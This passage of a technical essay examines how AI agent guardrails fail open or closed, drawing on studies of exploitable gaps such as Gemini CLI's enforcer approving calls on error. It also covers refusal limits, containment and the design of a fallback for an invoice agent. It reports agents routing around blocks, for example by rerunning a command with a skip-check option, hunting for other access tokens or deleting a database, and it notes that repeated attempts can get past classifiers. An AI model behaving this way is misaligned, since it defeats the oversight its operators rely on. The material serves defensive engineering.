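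If every check has to approve a call, adding different checks makes a stoppage more likely instead of providing redundancy. With five checks, each down for 0.1% of calls, at least one is down for about 0.5% of calls. A fail-closed agent making 10,000 calls a day then stops about 50 of them instead of ten. Bhavsar warns of a similar effect with wrong refusals. If five guardrails in a row each wrongly block 10% of legitimate requests, together they block 41%.

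A company can also move simple checks into the enforcement point, so they can run without the network. AISIX runs its keyword and personal-data checks this way, and they fail only on content the gateway can't read. The invoice agent's short policy could run locally too, although it would still need current supplier records.

Short retries handle restarts. If the policy server takes three seconds to come back, an enforcement point that tries again after one, two and four seconds gets its verdict without losing the call. An agent working overnight can wait much longer than one chatting with a person. Retrying is safe because it repeats only the check on a payment, not the payment itself. Retries don't help in a long outage or when the same content makes the check fail every time, and too many can overload a recovering server. A circuit breaker limits that load by suspending queries after repeated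 failures. In cdot65's Cursor plugin, though, every prompt and response goes through unscanned while the breaker is active, so a few failures can lead to a longer gap in scanning.

Cached decisions let an agent repeat an action the server recently approved. An approval that expires after ten minutes would cover most restarts and leave little time for the authority behind it to change. The cache also has to record every detail that mattered to the decision. If it stored only "may pay this supplier", the agent could change the account number and use the old approval to pay the fraudster. Storing the exact account and amount would be safer, but the approval would rarely apply because each of the eleven invoices is a new payment.

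The most useful remedy is to choose whether a check fails open or closed based on what is at stake. Bhavsar would block requests when a check that removes personal data fails, but let them through when a check on tone fails. In the invented example, suppose 9,500 of the 10,000 daily calls only read or draft, and the other 500 pay, send or edit. If the check fails closed only for those 500, the agent loses one call every two days instead of ten a day. If all the serious harm comes from those 500, this prevents as much of it as failing closed for every call would.

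If a check that scans incoming documents for injected instructions fails, letting the agent read a document unscanned could lead to a harmful tool call later. When a message scan fails, cdot65's OpenClaw plugin blocks sensitive tools and file edits, and warns the model to treat the content with extreme caution. The block is the firmer protection because the model may ignore the warning.

### Routes that the check never covered

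All of these remedies require the enforcement point to request a verdict. AISIX's guardrails check chat messages, the arguments of calls to outside tools and several other kinds of traffic, but not files that an application uploads or downloads through its file interface. A sentence that a guardrail would block in a chat message therefore goes unchecked in an uploaded file. The strict failure setting doesn't help, because it takes effect only when a check fails, and here no check runs.

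The gateway's logs don't show the gap either. When a guardrail that applies to a request fails open, AISIX usually records the reason, such as a timeout at a named service. An operator can then count these cases, set an alert and review the unscreened requests. For a file transfer, however, the guardrail fields are empty. *Guardrail Behavior* states this and advises companies to screen files before they reach the gateway.

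If the invoice company sent its PDFs to a model through this interface, its scan for injected instructions would never check them. An uncovered route can also let through more harmful calls than outages do. Suppose that 1% of the 10,000 daily calls take such a route and are harmful as often as the rest. One harmful call then gets through about every 100 days, ten times as often as with independent failures. An attacker who discovers the route can use it every day without having to break anything.

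Ordinary configuration changes can open such gaps. In AISIX, a guardrail applies only where someone has attached it. If an administrator deletes the model it was attached to, the guardrail stops checking anything, and the gateway logs a single warning. If the administrator puts the model in a group, requests to the group skip the model's own guardrail. Cursor's cloud agents sometimes have a temporary gap because they start in a read-only environment, where hooks don't run until the agent can write files. The agent can't change files during those turns, but it may read text that influences what it does later.

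Logs can't show these gaps, so a company has to test for them. It can list every route by which the agent takes in data or acts, send down each one a harmless item that the policy should block, and treat any item that gets through as a fault. It has to run these tests through the product itself, because a hook can work when run by hand and still fail in the product, as the Cursor user's did on Windows.

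## What a study of 40 agents found about failed checks

An agent's code may handle a failed check differently from how the vendor's documentation describes. In an October 2026 preprint, *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues examined the code of 40 popular open-source agents, including Codex, OpenClaw and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. They found 496 call sites (places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply) in 13.4 million lines of code.

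The study covers much more than security checks. At some call sites, a model decides whether a tool call may run, as a permission classifier does, but at others it picks the next tool, summarises a conversation or writes code. Of the results the models returned, 48% could determine what the program did next or run as code, and users never saw 73% of those results before they took effect.

### Working out which checks are missing

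A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so Weng and colleagues needed a separate account of what each call site should enforce. They divided the work among four AI agents, all running GPT-5.6 Sol. The first read the code around a call site and described its job without saying how the code did it. The second saw only that description and listed the constraints the job requires, for example that the model may choose only a tool the program offered. Each constraint had to prevent a failure the agent could name, without rejecting any legitimate reply. The third agent saw only the code and listed the constraints the program enforces. The fourth compared the two lists.

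The study produced 2,699 expected constraints. It counted a constraint as unmet if the code left it out, covered only some cases, enforced it too late or too weakly, or allowed what the constraint should forbid.

Three of the researchers reviewed the agents' output, checking all of it for most steps and a sample for the two largest. Two of them judged each item separately, and the third settled 604 disagreements. They made 17,428 judgements in all. The reviewers of the expected constraints couldn't see the code either. Agreement was between 0.91 and 0.99 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect. Agreement about the expected constraints was only 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, a more familiar measure, but kappa tends to be low when nearly every item gets the same answer, as happened here.

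A bigger concern is that the reviewers were correcting a model's lists. People who wrote their own lists would probably have agreed less. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might have included slightly different constraints.

### Three levels of assurance

The researchers graded each constraint by how strictly the program enforces it. The invoice examples in the table are invented, and the last column gives each level's share of the 5,017 constraints found in the code.

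| Level | How the constraint holds | Invoice example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The program asks the model to comply and never checks | The prompt tells the agent not to change bank details | 22% |
| Code-checked | The program tests the reply and rejects or repairs a bad one | The enforcement point refuses calls to `edit_supplier_record` | 70.5% |
| Capability-bound | The agent lacks the means to break the constraint | The agent has no tool that can edit supplier records | 7.6% |

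A model's mistake or an injected instruction can break a prompt-only constraint. A code-checked constraint fails only if the check has a bug, and a capability-bound constraint doesn't fail at all. The capability-bound level is a form of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege.

Developers often used weaker enforcement than a constraint required. Of the expected constraints that needed a capability limit, only 25% had one. Another 40% had a code check instead, and 8% had only an instruction in the prompt. Developers also left 268 simple format rules to the prompt, although code could have checked them. For example, the prompt in TradingAgents, which analyses stocks, includes an instruction to choose at most eight market indicators by their exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

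### Having checks and having enough of them

At 82% of call sites, the program runs checks both before and after it calls the model. But only 5.3% of call sites met all their expected constraints, and 63% of the constraints were unmet. The most common problem, affecting 39% of all expected constraints, was a check that covered only some values, conditions or paths. Another 15% had no counterpart in the code.

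Constraints on what a program may accept from the model were enforced least often, with 72% unmet. Programs nearly always check replies in some way, but they check whether a reply is readable more often than whether it is acceptable. Developers protected the riskier call sites only slightly better. Where a reply could decide what the program did next or run as code, 61% of constraints were unmet, compared with 66% elsewhere.

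The 5.3% figure is less alarming than it sounds. A typical job needed four constraints. If each had a 37% chance of being met, independently of the others, only about 2% of jobs would meet all four. Most of the difference between 82% and 5.3% therefore comes from counting a call site as failed if it misses even one constraint. The 63% figure is a fairer measure, though it gives an unchecked empty summary the same weight as a missing security check.

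### Errors that turn into approvals

Weng and colleagues found 146 gaps that they call fail-open handling, at 128 call sites in 30 of the 40 systems. Fail-open handling also accounted for 57 of the 130 constraints where the code permits what it should forbid.

The study counts a gap wherever a program falls back on a default when it should reject an invalid reply, so not all of the 146 gaps let an action past a security check. In one of its examples, the agent JARVIS makes no tool call unless the model's reply contains "yes". From a security standpoint, that default is a refusal.

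Gemini CLI has a security checker that approves tool calls when its own check fails. Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* describes the checker as optional and off by default, and says it uses a model to write tool policies based on the user's prompt and to enforce them. Before a tool call runs, the enforcer asks a model whether the call complies, and the model should answer allow, deny or ask the user. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the enforcer returns "allow". If a tool has no policy, the model judges the call against an empty one. Five of the six routes through this code approve the call, and the enforcer can deny it only if the reply is readable.

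Two outer guards are supposed to refuse the call when a checker crashes. But if the model service is down and the enforcer's request fails, the enforcer catches the error itself and returns an ordinary approval. The outer guards receive that approval instead of an error, so they let the call through. The Cursor user whose hook returned "allow" after an error had the same problem.

Setting the outermost layer to fail-closed therefore isn't enough. A company also has to test the inner check by breaking it, for example by cutting off its model or feeding it an unreadable reply, and seeing whether the tool call still runs.

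Programmers knew this kind of fault long before AI agents. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) calls it a "vacuous pass", meaning that a check reports success without examining what it was supposed to. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses lists "failing open" and has a separate entry that fits code that detects an error but reports success.

Google makes the opposite choice elsewhere. Gemini CLI also has a rule-based engine, and according to Google's *Policy engine*, a rule set to "ask the user" counts as a refusal when no user is present. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience V1 API* includes a guardrail with a `fail_open` setting, which is off by default, so a model error blocks the request. The enforcer's behaviour may be an oversight, or it may be deliberate, since Google describes the enforcer as an additional layer of protection.

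STORM, a program that researches and writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests either "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The code approves the topic unless the reply begins with "No", so it fails open when the model gives an unexpected answer, such as a lowercase "no" or a refusal to discuss the subject. It fails closed when the error handler catches an error, because the handler rejects the topic.

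The consequences are small for an article generator. But if the invoice company copied the design, its system would approve the change of bank details even after a reply such as "This account can't be verified, so no." Accepting only an exact "Yes." would fix this, but the system would then wrongly refuse a change whenever the model worded its approval differently.

In tests of Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, the policy engine denied a dangerous click every time, but the code that carries out clicks never read the decision. No failure setting would fix this. The attack worked in four of five runs. In the fifth, the agent flagged the link as leading to a different site.

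### How few attacks depended on failing open

The study's tracing of attacks produced its most useful result for a company choosing a failure setting. Weng and colleagues reviewed all 1,697 gaps by hand and found 290 that were technically exploitable, meaning that an attacker or a model error could supply a bad value through a real entry point and the program would act on it without further checks.

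They then asked whether each attack would still work if the program enforced the missing constraint. Enforcing it would have blocked the attack for 48 gaps and narrowed it for another 66.

| Kind of gap | Total | Exploitable | Constraint would block the attack | Constraint would narrow the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open handling | 146 | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| Action not checked against those offered | 138 | 26 | 19 | 4 |
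| Check missing on some paths | 101 | 30 | 0 | 23 |
| All gaps | 1,697 | 290 | 48 | 66 |

Sixteen percent of fail-open gaps were exploitable, compared with 17% of other gaps. But the missing constraint was on the attack path in only one of the 23 exploitable fail-open cases.

The two figures differ because several gaps can affect the same model output, and an attack through one makes the others count as exploitable too. For example, a program might fail to reject empty replies and also fail to check that the model chose a tool it was offered. If an attacker exploits the second gap by getting the model to name a forbidden tool, the first gap also counts as exploitable, even though rejecting empty replies would not stop the attack.

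This is good evidence that most fail-open code doesn't need urgent fixing. A developer with limited time should probably first make the program reject actions it never offered, then improve its error handling.

The single case out of 146 is much weaker evidence about attackers who can make the check fail, so a company whose check an outsider could take offline can't rely on it. Weng and colleagues considered bad replies caused by hostile content or a model's mistake, but not an attacker who overloads the policy service so that no reply arrives. They excluded faults in parsing and retry code that all of a call site's outputs share, where a lot of failure handling sits. They also excluded faults that need a non-default setting, which probably removed Gemini CLI's enforcer.

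### Runtime tests and patches

The 114 gaps on an attack path came from 60 underlying faults, which the researchers call mechanisms. For each one, they first passed the predicted bad value directly to the agent's own code to confirm that it got past the default defences. They rated nine of the mechanisms critical and 21 high in severity.

The study then tested whether a real model would produce the bad value. For each of 58 mechanisms, it tried up to ten wordings with deepseek-v4-flash, stopped at the first that worked, and reran that wording five times. Thirty-six mechanisms triggered this way, and two more needed no model, so 38 of the 60 triggered.

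Because the researchers allowed ten attempts, this shows that a fault can happen, but not how often it would. They also used one model for every agent, so a product's usual model might resist more or fewer of the attacks.

Some faults needed no attacker. In all five runs, JARVIS chose a tool outside the list it had been given, because the model made up names that happened to exist in the full catalogue. If a model's reply contains a certain marker, the coding agent Codewhale runs part of the reply as Python without approval or a sandbox, although its documentation calls the feature "sandboxed". The model never ran the attacker's code, but in one run it mentioned the marker while explaining its refusal, and Codewhale ran two fragments of the explanation as code.

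Of the 22 mechanisms that never triggered, 15 were stopped because the model, or a safeguard in the service running it, declined to produce the bad value. That protection is outside the agent's code, so a company could lose it by switching to a cheaper model, even if the code stays the same.

The researchers patched all 38 triggered mechanisms with changes of 1 to 366 lines. The original attack then failed against every one, and a variant failed against 35. Since they wrote each patch knowing the attack it had to stop, the first result is less informative than the number of faults they closed completely, which was 23. Some of the other 15 stayed partly open because closing them would require judging what a text means. Existing tests could run for 19 of the patched mechanisms, and all the tests passed, so the patches don't appear to have broken much.

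### Labelling untrusted text in the prompt

Three of the fixes only added a label to the prompt that marked certain text as untrusted. One label removed the harmful effect, another changed nothing, and in the third case the attack failed with or without the label. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a developer can't assume such a label works. Unlike information-flow labels, which an enforcement point checks in code, these labels work only if the model follows them.

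A larger test of warnings had similar results. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents built on seven open models, which had to report counts using data sources that sometimes failed silently. With no safeguard, the agents gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with a fault. When an early version of the researchers' check warned them, they still gave a wrong count 64.4% of the time. When code accepted only counts that had passed the check, the share of wrong answers fell to between 0.5% and 24.8%, depending on the model.

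A short prompt allowing the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. The agents had noticed the warnings but seem to have assumed they had to give a number anyway. A company that relies on warnings should at least tell the agent that stopping is an acceptable result. Even then, a hostile document, unlike faulty data, can include text urging the model to ignore the warning.

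### Whether other studies agree

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) also found inadequate checks. Every agent in its tests had at least one serious weakness. OpenClaw, one of Weng and colleagues' 40 systems, was vulnerable to every attack despite its formal threat model and some policy enforcement. OpenClaw's security audit checked for one dangerous kind of instruction but detected only one way of writing it.

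In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) inspected the coding agents Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, and worked out which combinations of agent, user and reviewer could cause each one. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the built-in file editor but leaves the shell available, so the agent can achieve the same 537 outcomes as in the ordinary Build mode without the user taking part. This supports the finding that developers often check one way of performing an action and miss another. Some commands in Codex could also avoid the review meant for them, but its sandbox still protected files outside the project.

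The two studies describe Gemini CLI's model-based reviewer differently. Chen and colleagues count it as a required participant in every action that reaches it. In the mode that hardly ever asks the user, adding the reviewer raises the average number of participants needed from 1.01 to 1.99. This count is correct as long as the reviewer responds. If Gemini CLI treats reviewer errors as approvals, as Weng and colleagues found, it needs nobody's agreement during an outage, and the average falls back towards 1.01. Each team examined specific versions of the software, so the code may also have changed between them.

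The little evidence available suggests that closed-source agents don't have better checks than open-source ones, even though companies usually review their code before release. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports on attacks that IBM's researchers carried out, with permission, against two proprietary agents in 2025. Both had weaknesses similar to those in open-source agents, and their developers had relied too heavily on user review and on matching commands against fixed patterns. Two products are too few to draw conclusions about the whole market.

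Weng and colleagues privately reported all 38 triggered mechanisms to the agents' maintainers, along with their patches. The preprint doesn't say how the maintainers responded. As of November 2026, Google doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the Gemini CLI enforcer. The company may not have received a report about it, because the researchers reported only the faults they had triggered.

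## What an agent should still do after a failure

After a refusal, an agent still has its task, its tools and everything it has read, so it will usually try something else. Anthropic gives two examples adapted from its internal incident log. In one, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skips the check. In the other, an agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did before it deleted the database.

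A company can limit what the agent does next in several ways. The table lists them from mildest to most severe.

| Fallback | What it protects | What it costs | Failure it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one call and continue | Whatever that call would have changed | A retry or a skipped step | A single refusal or a brief outage |
| Allow only reading | Everything the agent could change | All work that ends in an action | A longer outage of the check |
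| Hand over to a person | Actions that depend on facts the system lacks | Someone's time, and a wait if nobody is there | Repeated refusals or a doubtful request |
| End the run | Whatever the agent would have done next | Unfinished and possibly half-finished work | A fault that doesn't clear |
| Revoke credentials | Everything those credentials can reach | Every other job that uses them | Signs that an attacker controls the agent or has its credentials |

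### Refusing one call and carrying on

Claude Code's auto mode normally uses the mildest fallback. The agent receives the reason for a refusal and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent refusals. The agent may then retry it.

Anthropic argues that ending the session at every false refusal would make long tasks impractical. Its launch figures support this. If the classifier wrongly refuses 0.4% of harmless calls, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false refusal in 200 calls is

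1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

More than half of such runs would end for no good reason.

OpenAI gives Codex a stricter instruction after a refusal, which is not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround or indirect means. Codex may continue only with a "materially safer alternative". Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of refusals, but they don't explain how they decided what was acceptable.

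### Limits on repeated refusals

Both instructions are text that the agent may ignore, and an agent that keeps trying may eventually get a harmful action past the classifier. With the 17% miss rate from Anthropic's launch test, and independent attempts, the chance that at least one of k harmful attempts gets through is

1 − 0.83ᵏ.

That is 43% for three attempts and 98% for 20. The real figures are probably lower, because a classifier tends to label similar commands the same way.

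Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the next action. Codex ends its current turn (the work it does in reply to one message) after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. According to OpenAI, any result other than a refusal resets the count of consecutive refusals. An agent that alternates harmful requests with harmless ones would therefore never reach three refusals in a row, but it would reach ten in 50 reviews.

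At a false refusal rate of 0.4%, an agent doing harmless work would make about 5,000 calls before being refused 20 times. If a session reaches 20 refusals much sooner, something other than the normal error rate is causing them. Anthropic says the usual cause is that the classifier lacks information about the systems of the company using the agent, which an administrator can supply.

An unattended run has no user to ask, so when auto mode launched, Claude Code ended any such run that reached either refusal limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. The change prevents a few false refusals from ending a nightly job, but it also removes what Anthropic had called a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent. A company that still wants this protection has to count the refusals itself and stop the process from outside.

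### When the classifier fails during a session

Claude Code blocks an action if its classifier is unavailable or returns something unreadable. These faults are usually brief, and the agent often retries by itself within seconds.

Sometimes a separate safety filter rejects the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. The filter would reject a second request too, so Claude Code tells the agent to move on to other tasks and doesn't count the rejection towards the limits. If the conversation has become too long for the classifier and Claude Code can't shorten it, a user at the keyboard gets an ordinary permission prompt. In an unattended run, Claude Code skips the action and the agent continues working.

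Where Anthropic's server reviews the actions, Claude Code also tells the agent whether one retry could help. According to Anthropic, it stops the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict, and an unattended run then ends with an error. A long outage can therefore end an unattended run, although repeated refusals can't. This difference makes some sense, because an agent can respond to a refusal by choosing another action but can't fix an outage.

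If auto mode is unavailable when a session starts, Claude Code starts in Manual mode. Someone at the keyboard then sees more prompts, while an unattended run may be unable to take actions that need approval.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex also blocks an action if it can't build the reviewer's prompt, the review session fails, the reviewer's reply is unreadable or the review times out. After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that the delay alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

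An OpenClaw setting controls what happens when a command needs a person's approval but OpenClaw can't reach any screen on which to ask. *Exec approvals*, in OpenClaw's documentation for a June 2026 version, gives "deny" as the default. The owner can instead let allowlisted commands run, or all commands. With the last option, any command can run when the connection to the approval screen is lost, so it suits only a machine whose contents the owner is willing to lose.

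### Why reading isn't always safe

Anthropic suggests continuing with read-only tasks during a classifier outage, but Claude Code doesn't restrict the agent to them. Edits to most project files bypass the classifier, so they continue as before. Web requests stop unless the user has already allowed them.

Stopping web requests is sensible because a request to read a page can also send data. If an agent opens a web address that ends in a supplier's account number, whoever runs the site receives that number. Anthropic's synthetic tests of data theft included passwords placed in web addresses.

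Reading can also bring in an attacker's instructions, which stay in the conversation after the outage ends. An agent that reads a hostile PDF while payments are off can act on it once payments are restored. Before restoring permissions, a company should start a new session or make sure the material is still labeled untrusted. If the scanner for injected text has failed, the agent shouldn't read new outside documents.

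Under the SANS and AWS guidance, no single agent should combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent restricted to reading still has all three if it can open both company files and arbitrary web pages.

In Codex's read-only mode, the agent can read files and answer questions, but needs approval to edit files, run commands or use the network. Web search has its own setting, and by default returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection, but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

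AegisAgent, a small open-source gateway for agents, changes what an agent may read depending on the failure. According to its *Fail-closed behavior guide*, when the queue for security events is full, the gateway refuses high-risk actions and anything that changes data, because it couldn't record them. It still evaluates low-risk reads normally, since a full queue is no reason to distrust the agent. If someone has frozen the agent, usually because they distrust it, the gateway refuses reads as well.

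If the gateway itself is unreachable, however, AegisAgent's client software refuses every protected call, including harmless reads. The component that normally decides which calls are harmless is down, so a company that wants its agent to keep reading during an outage needs a short list of safe reads stored locally at the enforcement point.

### Handing over to a person who may be away

An agent can ask a person to decide on a doubtful request, but people don't always review approval prompts carefully, and an overnight run may have to wait hours for an answer.

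When an agent in Claude Code's auto mode tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder, the user has two minutes to answer a prompt in the terminal. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses the deletion and tells the agent what to do instead, so the rest of the work can continue. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses such deletions immediately until the user sends a new message.

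OpenClaw notifies the main agent when someone denies a command, so that the agent stops waiting for the result. It doesn't notify subagents, which handle parts of a task for the main agent, so a company that relies on them should set its own deadline for them.

The proposed action can also change during a delay. OpenClaw stores the command when it asks for approval and rejects the run if someone has altered the command since. For a script, it also tries to identify the file that will run, and refuses to run the script if that file has changed. AegisAgent's approvals expire, work only once and cover only the exact action the person saw.

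In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a refused action. The reviewer checks the retry and takes the user's approval into account, but can refuse again where the policy doesn't let users override the refusal.

### When stopping leaves work half done

According to guidance on preparing for AI incidents hosted by NIST, the US standards institute, killing an agent in an emergency can do more damage than the attacker, because it can corrupt the systems that depend on the agent's work.

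Suppose the invoice agent pays a supplier with one tool call and marks the invoice as paid with another. If the run ends between the two, the money has gone but the invoice still looks unpaid, and the next run may pay it again. Similarly, a database migration moves records into a new layout. If it stops halfway, the records are split between the old layout and the new, and a program that expects only one of them may fail.

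The simplest remedy is to combine steps that belong together. A single payment tool could record the intended payment, send it and update the invoice, with no new permission check between steps. If a migration fits into one database transaction, the database applies either all of the changes or none.

Longer jobs need a saved record of progress. If an agent is paying eleven invoices, for example, the program outside the model can write "about to pay invoice 7" to a list before that payment and "paid" afterwards. If the run stops, the list might show six payments completed, one started and four untouched. A new run can skip the six and start the four, but it has to find out whether the seventh payment went through.

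Rollback means restoring an earlier state, as Caper does after its reviewer refuses a command. It works for files and databases if an intact copy exists, but it can't undo a completed bank transfer. The company can only ask for the money back, and a fraudster won't return it.

### Retrying without paying twice

If the bank doesn't confirm a payment, the agent can't tell whether the request got lost on the way there or the confirmation got lost on the way back. Let u be the chance that the bank made the payment, D the cost of a duplicate payment and L the cost of paying late. Retrying blindly is cheaper only if

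uD < (1 − u)L.

Suppose recovering a duplicate payment costs €200 and a late fee costs €50. The agent should retry only if the probability that the first payment went through (u) is below 20%.

An idempotent operation f is safe to retry because repeating it has no further effect: f(f(s)) = f(s) for every state s. Setting a supplier's payment limit to €25,000 is idempotent, while raising it by €1,000 isn't. A payment can become idempotent if the request carries a unique key and the bank ignores any repeat with the same key. The enforcement point should create the key and save it before the first attempt. If the model generated a new key after a restart, the bank would treat the retry as a new payment.

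Without such a key, it is safer to count failed attempts towards a permission's quota, as Agenra does. Its monitor deducts each attempt before the tool runs, so an attempt with an unknown outcome counts too. With a quota of one, Shivakumar and colleagues have the monitor reject a second send even if the first failed. This guarantees at most one successful payment, but if the first request never reached the bank, the supplier remains unpaid until somebody intervenes.

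Raising the quota to two would allow a retry after a failure, but also a second payment after a success. Shivakumar and colleagues found the same problem in their example of an agent that emails a report. A larger sending quota didn't break any existing work, but it let the agent send the report twice. They suggest that a larger quota for address lookups can be useful, because the application may need to check the recipient's address again. A company can likewise allow repeated lookups while keeping a strict limit on payments.

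Claude Code applies similar caution when its connection to the model fails. It can retry a request up to ten times if the failure occurs before any of the reply arrives. If the connection breaks after the model has completed a tool call, Claude Code doesn't send the request again, because that could run the same call twice. It keeps the finished part of the reply and continues from the tool call's results.

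### Revoking credentials and containing an agent

Ending a run doesn't stop an attacker who has copied the agent's credentials. A demonstration published by the Cloud Security Alliance compares two ways to lock the attacker out of AWS. The faster way is to add a rule that denies all access to the role the company's program uses, but this also blocks the legitimate program. The narrower way is to revoke only the active sessions.

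The narrower option works better against stolen credentials than against a hijacked agent, because an agent that can log in again will return with the same injected instructions still in its conversation.

The SANS and AWS guidance would therefore contain an agent on four layers at once, as Help Net Security reports:

- revoke its credentials and suspend its sessions
- block outgoing network traffic
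- disable its tools and freeze its state
- restrict access to data and increase logging

The layers cover each other's gaps. For example, revoking credentials doesn't stop the agent from deleting a local file, but disabling its tools does. Freezing the agent's state keeps a record of half-finished work, which killing the process could lose. The guidance also calls for unchangeable backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach, a separation PocketOS's backups lacked.

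Containment begins without a person's confirmation when the agent's behaviour crosses a set threshold. The reason given in the guidance is that an agent, unlike a person, won't stop to reconsider when it sees a warning.

Automatic containment disrupts legitimate work when the alarm is false, and an attacker could set it off deliberately for that purpose. The guidance hosted by NIST recommends deciding in advance what each component does for the business, how to contain it, what harm each option would do and who has the authority to accept that harm. Suspending one of the invoice agent's sessions on weak evidence would do little harm. Revoking credentials that the agent shares with the payroll system could leave employees unpaid, so the company should give the agent its own credentials.

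### The invoice agent on Friday evening

The company can combine these fallbacks into a few states. It processes each invoice in a separate session. The enforcement point, not the model, moves the agent between states.

| What happens | State | What stays allowed | What restores full permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule or the default refuses a call | Normal | Everything the rules permit | Nothing to restore |
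| The policy server is still silent after short retries | Draft only | Reading invoices already in the queue and drafting payments | The server answers a test query, and every draft then gets its own check |
| The server fails only on calls from one invoice | Invoice set aside | Work on the other invoices | An employee examines that invoice |
| The policy refuses three calls in a row in one session | Handed over | Work in the other sessions | An employee reviews the refused calls and opens a new session |
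| The bank doesn't confirm a payment | Invoice locked | Payments for the other invoices | The bank's records show whether it paid |
| The agent's program crashes | Stopped | Nothing | An operator restarts it from the saved list, after checking any payment marked as started |
| The agent tries to send supplier data to an unknown address | Contained | Nothing, but logging continues | Security staff investigate and issue new credentials |

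On Friday evening, the policy server times out when the agent proposes adding the new bank account. The enforcement point blocks the call, switches the agent to draft-only mode and sends the accounts department a fixed message that contains no text from the agent. The agent still drafts the eleven payments to long-standing suppliers.

If the server recovers twenty minutes later, the enforcement point submits each draft for a fresh check, and the eleven payments go through. If the server stays down all weekend, an employee can check the drafts on Monday and make the payments by hand.

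Either way, the €18,400 invoice stays on hold until an employee calls the supplier on the number already on file. If the supplier confirms the new account, the employee can update the record and pay the invoice by hand that day. The agent can't pay it until the 14-day ban ends.
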